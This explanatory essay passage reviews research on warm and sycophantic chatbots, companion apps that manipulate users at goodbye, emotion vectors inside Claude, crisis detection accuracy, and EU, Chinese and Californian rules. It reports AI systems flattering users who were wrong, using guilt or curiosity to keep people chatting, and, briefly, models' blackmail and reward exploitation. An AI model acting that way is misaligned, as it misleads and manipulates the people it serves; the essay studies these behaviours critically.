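A second experiment by Shi and colleagues partly supports the original finding. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. Warm training barely affected accuracy on misconceptions, but it lowered scores on a test of honesty under pressure by an average of 15 points. Training with a tone suited to each topic (for example, firm for sycophancy and warm for emotional support) raised honesty scores by 2 points. A uniformly warm tone therefore seems to make models less honest under pressure, even when the training data suits the tests.

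### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also flatter people about their own behaviour, where there may be no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026).

Researchers gave language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided in every case that the writer was wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one writer who had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human commenter explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised the park.

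The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as deception. On general requests for advice, their endorsement rate was 48% above the human rate. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, appears to be an average of these three figures, so it is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. They rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect of sycophantic replies on these ratings.

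| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

(Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported only the first and third experiments.)

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the imagined conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. A company that relied on such ratings would reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise, much as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4o.

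The effect was smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. The experiments compared support with criticism but not with a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured intentions straight after one conversation, so it can't show whether friendships suffered.

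### Friendly disagreement

The first experiment also tested warmth separately from agreement. Cheng and colleagues wrote the supportive and critical replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship. A chatbot can therefore presumably tell someone kindly that she was wrong without making the criticism less effective. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder is also unlikely to help.

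This fits with the training studies. Warm training may make a model agree too much, but it is the agreement that misleads the user.

Developers who try to remove sycophancy can also remove deserved support. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. At first, seven of the models each withheld validation in at most 5.5% of those 110 conversations. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, did so in 26.4%.

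Instructing the models to be factual made all eight less sycophantic. But across all 500 conversations, seven of the models withheld deserved validation significantly more often, and about half of the new failures were severe. Sycophancy also tended to build up during a conversation, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. A company that tests only single replies would miss most of them.

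Telling a model to vary its warmth by topic may work better than telling it to be warm throughout. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it did better on trivia than with any of their other instructions. Telling it to be warm throughout cut its accuracy from 73% to 62%.

### A companion that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard working paper, examined how six popular apps respond when users say goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

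Five of the apps responded manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to need her, or hinted at something she would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app can't prove that the business model matters, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

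The audit can't establish that the companies intended this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be clingy.

The researchers measured the effect with their own chatbot, which 1,161 adults talked to for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it claimed to exist solely for the user, they stayed for 42 seconds.

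Curiosity explained much of why people stayed when the AI said "one more thing", while more forceful appeals made some people angry enough to argue. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of 250 conversations where people had kept talking after a manipulative farewell, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and the experiment doesn't show that such messages make people dependent. But the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" message, was also the least likely to put people off. In another experiment with 1,137 people, those who saw it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who saw a neutral farewell, so users' complaints are unlikely to end its use.

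None of these tactics requires a model to recognise emotion. The companion only has to detect the word "goodbye" and send a reply that exploits the user's curiosity or politeness.

### Evidence that warm replies comfort people

De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which talking to AI companions eased loneliness because people felt heard. In one of these studies, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. The data contains 2,198 conversations, exactly seven per person, so it probably leaves out anyone who gave up early. A week is also too short to find out whether people end up seeing their friends more or less.

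AI replies can also sound more compassionate than those of professionals. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The evaluators were third parties, so their ratings are better evidence of how compassionate a reply sounds than of whether it comforted the person who needed it. The higher counselling scores after warm training have a similar weakness, because another language model gave them.

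Warm replies may still help users. Someone whose dog has just died may want kindness more than information, and she hasn't said anything that needs correcting, so a supportive tone may be much of what she needs. A study could measure this benefit too by asking users again after a month, provided that the warm and neutral chatbots gave the same advice.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

All these studies examine a model's replies. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, examines the internal workings of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

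They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" or "calm". They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and calculated a direction for each emotion:

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}$$

Here $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activity for stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text.

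The directions, or "emotion vectors", responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the vectors' activity changed as researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous. The "loving" vector was active just before the model replied to each of 12 emotional messages, which included good and bad news.

The researchers then altered the model's internal activations directly. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change the activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated alternative from 50% to about 77% with "blissful"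 and about 15% with "hostile".

Sofroniew and colleagues report that these vectors also affect how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail or exploits flaws in its reward, so representations of emotion can influence how safely a model behaves. This is a little like affective empathy, since a user's distress can activate a representation that changes the model's behaviour. But the change can be for the worse, and the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story, rather than a lasting mood.

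*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions how closely the emotion patterns inside Claude resemble human emotion. Human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, while the model's patterns seem consistent and distinct. Emotions also reorganise a person's attention, decision speed and motivation, and the paper finds no comparable change in Claude. The first difference may partly result from the method, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction for each emotion however much the stories vary.

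It is unclear whether developers can reduce sycophancy without making a model cold. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that steering two models towards critical roles made them less sycophantic. It also cites research suggesting that sycophancy has several components that developers could alter separately. In another study it cites, however, more agreeable personas tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Warmth and agreement may be separable in principle but still tend to occur together in the personas that developers choose.

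### When to be warm

Warmth is safest when a user mainly wants comfort and has said nothing that needs correcting. It is riskier when the user is sad and mistaken, or wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel. Recognising sadness isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because that also depends on whether the user's belief is true and what the other person in the quarrel might say. The risk also depends on what the company gains from keeping the user in the conversation, since a companion app that recognises loneliness could use it to persuade the user to stay when they try to say goodbye.

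The bank could reduce the risk by having its software look up the refund date before writing a kind message around it. Rewriting for warmth can change the content, so the bank should also test the result. It could send each question several times, with and without a sad sentence and a false belief, and check that the refund date stays the same.

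## Using emotion detection to protect people

The bank also has to decide what its software should do when a customer types that she can't go on. The message could trigger a step that people have chosen in advance, such as showing a helpline number or passing the chat to a trained employee. This avoids the incentive problem in Hibbard's proposal, because the software gets no reward for making her seem happier and so has no incentive to tamper with her expression or hang up on her. However, it can still misread her.

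A drowsiness alarm in a car is the simplest example. A camera tracks the driver's eyelids, and the car beeps if they stay closed too long. The system detects a physical state rather than an emotion, and a mistaken beep does little harm to a driver who is awake. But if the alarm beeps too often, drivers will ignore it or switch it off.

The bank can bring back the bad incentive if it judges its software by how few distress alerts it raises, because staff can then improve the result by making the detector less sensitive.

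### From a message to a helpline

In a typical design, a classifier reads each message, perhaps with the earlier conversation, and estimates the probability that the user is in danger. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service acts, for example by changing the reply, showing a helpline, alerting a human reviewer or contacting someone the user knows. The chatbot's main model can also detect danger itself, without a separate classifier.

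OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a mix of these steps. The company trained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and suggest professional help. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The training relied on written guides to good and bad replies, which OpenAI had outside experts review. Training a model with such guides is different from rewarding it when users cheer up.

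Such a system is meant to detect danger, which is not quite the same as detecting an emotion. Someone may calmly mention a plan to kill herself, while someone else may be sobbing about a football match. Detecting danger from words also avoids relying on software to recognise fear and sadness from tone of voice, which it often fails to do.

Protection based on emotion detection can fail at several points. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company was adjusting the thresholds and working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. A user may also express suicidal intent in one chat and then open a new one. To respond properly in the second, the service has to remember something very private from the first.

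### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble and how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the replies.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
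| Acceptable replies, automated test of hard cases | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The percentages can't be added together because some users appear in more than one column. For every 100 million users, 0.15% is 150,000 people a week.

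The improvements are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate of undesired replies in real use. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. The company also used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance in automated tests, so if a guide is wrong, the model can learn to satisfy it without helping users.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than the automated tests because people judged more than 1,800 replies. The ratings also show smaller improvements, though this may be partly because the automated tests compared the update with an earlier GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o. Even experts often disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone in crisis. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

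All of these results come from OpenAI, and the clinicians were working with the company. An independent test would need conversations that OpenAI hadn't seen, including some in which the user only hints at suicide, and ordinary conversations to measure false alarms. It should also record whether users accepted the help, since mentioning a helpline does little for a user who then closes the window.

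### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when few people are at risk. Its sensitivity is another name for its recall, and its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly leaves alone. If $p$ is the share of people at risk, the precision of its alerts is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

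Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 0.15% of them are at risk, and its detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which makes 9,985 false alarms. Only about 12% of its 11,335 alerts are correct.

The specificity would have to be about 99.86% for half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity. The company could reach this by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more people at risk. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

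To reach a specificity of 99% per user, a detector also needs a much higher specificity per message. If each user sends 100 harmless messages in a week and false alarms are independent, the detector has to classify about 99.99% of those messages correctly to limit false alarms to 1% of users.

The same problem affects estimates of how many people are at risk. If a company simply counts the users its detector flags, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would produce a count of about 0.15% when the true rate is 0.06%. OpenAI doesn't say in its post how it corrected for false alarms, although it warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. A count could also be too low, because many people in danger never mention it to a chatbot.

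### When a false alarm is acceptable

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens next. If helping someone at risk does $B$ units of good and bothering someone who isn't does $C$ units of harm, acting on an alert is worthwhile on average when

$$\text{precision} \times B > (1-\text{precision}) \times C$$

In the example, there are about 7.4 false alarms for each correct alert, so $B$ has to be more than 7.4 times $C$. Showing a helpline number easily passes this test, because it might save one person's life and the seven or so others just see a number they don't need.

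If the company instead sent the police to all eight, officers would visit seven people who didn't need help, and some of those people might be hurt or lose trust in the service. The visit could also frighten the person who did need help. A company should therefore demand far better evidence before it calls the police than before it shows a phone number.

A human reviewer can provide some of that evidence. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the true alerts and dismiss 95% of the false ones. They would pass on 1,080 true alerts and about 499 false ones, so 68% of the alerts they passed on would be true. But the process would find only 72% of the people at risk, down from 90% without review. Review would also be expensive, because at five minutes per alert, 11,335 alerts would take about 945 hours, a week's work for 24 full-time reviewers. A service with 100 million users would need about 2,400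 reviewers if it received alerts at this rate every week.

The chatbot could instead ask the user directly whether she is safe. This takes almost no effort and often gives better information than another classifier would, though some people will deny being in danger. The chatbot should show the helpline whatever she answers.

### Screening for depression by voice

Depression is much more common than suicidal planning, so a less accurate detector can be useful. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested software that analyses at least 25 seconds of speech. The study compared the software's output with people's scores on the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question survey of symptoms. The software had a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 74% for scores that suggest at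 least moderate depression. Some of the researchers worked for Kintsugi, which developed the software.

If 100 of 1,000 patients would score that high, the software would correctly flag 71 of them and wrongly flag 234 of the other 900, so about 23% of its alerts would be right. That rate is acceptable if an alert leads to a conversation with a doctor, but far too low to justify refusing someone a job.

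A clinic that can give patients the PHQ-9 also has little reason to estimate their answers from their voices, since the questionnaire has nine questions and takes a few minutes. The software would be more useful where nobody would otherwise ask these questions, and the obvious response to an alert is to offer the questionnaire.

### The European ban at work and in education

The law treats the same software differently depending on whom it monitors and what it measures. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data here means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as face or voice.

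The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban rests partly on the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. An employee can hardly refuse to have her face analysed if her manager insists. The Act also mentions that emotion recognition has limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, three of the four criteria that Barrett's review applied to faces.

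The bank may therefore face different rules for the two voices on a single phone call. It can't use software to infer its agent's emotions, but CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists tracking call-centre customers' emotions among the uses outside the ban. If the software might process both voices, the bank should make sure that it doesn't track the agent's emotions, according to the European Commission's guidelines. The ban also covers job applicants. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes it as applying from recruitment to dismissal.

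Uses of emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban count as high-risk and carry more duties. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus delayed them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by safety law.

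Under the Omnibus, companies must still tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. This duty comes from Article 50 of the Act, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the article's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. So the bank has to tell the caller now, but most of the high-risk duties won't apply for more than a year.

Data protection law may still stop the bank, even if the AI Act's ban doesn't cover its use of emotion recognition. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection rules by using AI to recognise emotions in the voices of employees and customers, and ordered it to stop.

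The medical and safety exception is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that therapeutic uses should involve certified medical devices, and that general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to look for fraud. Software that detects fatigue in pilots or professional drivers doesn't need the exception, because pain and fatigue aren't emotions under the Act. In practice this distinction can be hard to apply, since a tired person may look much like a sad one.

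The ban also leaves out emotions inferred from written text. A school that used webcams to look for suicidal pupils would probably need the safety exception, but the ban wouldn't apply if the school scanned their messages instead. Leaving out text makes some sense if the ban is meant to address unreliable face reading, but less if it is meant to protect privacy, because a pupil's messages may reveal far more about her than her face does.

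### Rules for companions in China and California

The EU ban limits emotion detection, but China and California have begun to require some of it, at least for chatbots that people treat as companions. China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm City-Yuwa, is a full Japanese translation, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) is an English summary. California's law is the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243.

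| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that imitate a person to provide ongoing emotional interaction | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| User shows extreme emotion | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help | No separate duty |
| User seems suicidal | Step in with help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to a crisis service |
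| User seems dependent | Show a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI | No separate duty |
| Reminders during long use | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for users known to be minors |
| Enforcement | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws exclude ordinary customer service, so they don't cover the bank's refund software. They might cover a companion app, or a bank assistant that customers came to treat as a friend.

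China's rules go further than California's because they require providers to look for danger. Providers must identify risks to their users promptly and cover in their safety assessments how they recognise people in a crisis. California's duty begins when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, though a provider presumably still needs some way to notice this. Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity for detection.

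This matters most for China's requirement to contact someone the user knows. If a provider did so for every alert in the earlier example, it would alarm more than seven families for each one with a relative at risk. The Measures make this less likely by requiring contact only when the user clearly shows a threat to life or health, or is suffering a major financial loss. An earlier draft also required providers to pass suicidal users to human operators, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final text requires providers to step in and help but doesn't mention a human operator, so the first person to learn of the crisis may be a relative with no training.

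The Measures also bar providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent, manipulating them into unreasonable decisions, or aiming to replace their social lives. Providers must stop when a user asks to leave. The "one more thing" message that kept people chatting after they had said goodbye would be hard to defend under this rule. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

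From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This number is a poor measure of how well they protect people. A company could report more referrals because more of its users were suicidal, because its detector found more of them, or because it raised more false alarms. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which might lead companies to measure accuracy, but it sets no minimum accuracy for those methods.

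### Privacy, performance and the duty to protect

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and a company has to process those messages to detect a crisis. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the annual reports required by California's SB 243 will contain no personal information about users. However, the law doesn't limit what companies keep in their own records. For a chatbot, the extra intrusion from crisis detection can be small, because the model has to process the message anyway to answer it. The intrusion is larger for a bank that starts analysing callers' voices, and larger still if either company keeps a list of its distressed customers.

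Such a list would be valuable to someone who wanted to exploit the people on it. The governance researcher Xin Yanyan warns in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that companies may use what people confide for commercial purposes, and that AI can identify emotional weaknesses and use them to prolong conversations. Companies should therefore keep the output of a crisis detector away from advertising, sales and ordinary training. China's Measures require part of this by forbidding training on users' sensitive personal data without separate consent.

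Monitoring also changes how people behave. If the bank scored its agents' voices for friendliness, they would learn to sound friendly all day, however they felt. This would tire them and make the scores less informative. Someone whose face or voice doesn't fit the software's criteria would have to work harder for the same score. Such monitoring may not help customers either, since they might care more about getting a refund than about how friendly the agent sounds.

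Users in danger have more serious reasons to hide their feelings. If people learn that certain words lead to a call to their parents or the police, some will stop using them. Suppose a fifth of the 1,500 people at risk in the earlier example do so. The detector would then find 90% of the remaining 1,200, or 1,080 people, instead of 1,350. A drastic response can therefore leave more people without help, even if the detector is just as accurate. Showing a helpline number is much less likely to have this effect.

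But companies also have a duty to protect people. A company that invites people to confide in its chatbot, and can recognise a clear statement of suicidal intent, can't reasonably ignore one just because most of its weaker alerts are false. Privacy is a good reason not to store the conversation or tell many people about it, but a poor reason to withhold help within it. The duty is weaker when a company would have to start new surveillance to find people at risk, especially with a method as unreliable as reading faces.

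Xin leaves open where a platform's intervention should stop. A service could settle some cases by asking users, when they sign up, whom to contact in an emergency and what would justify doing so. A woman who is afraid of her husband could then name her sister. Children are harder to protect this way because the guardian a company contacts may be the person the child is afraid of.
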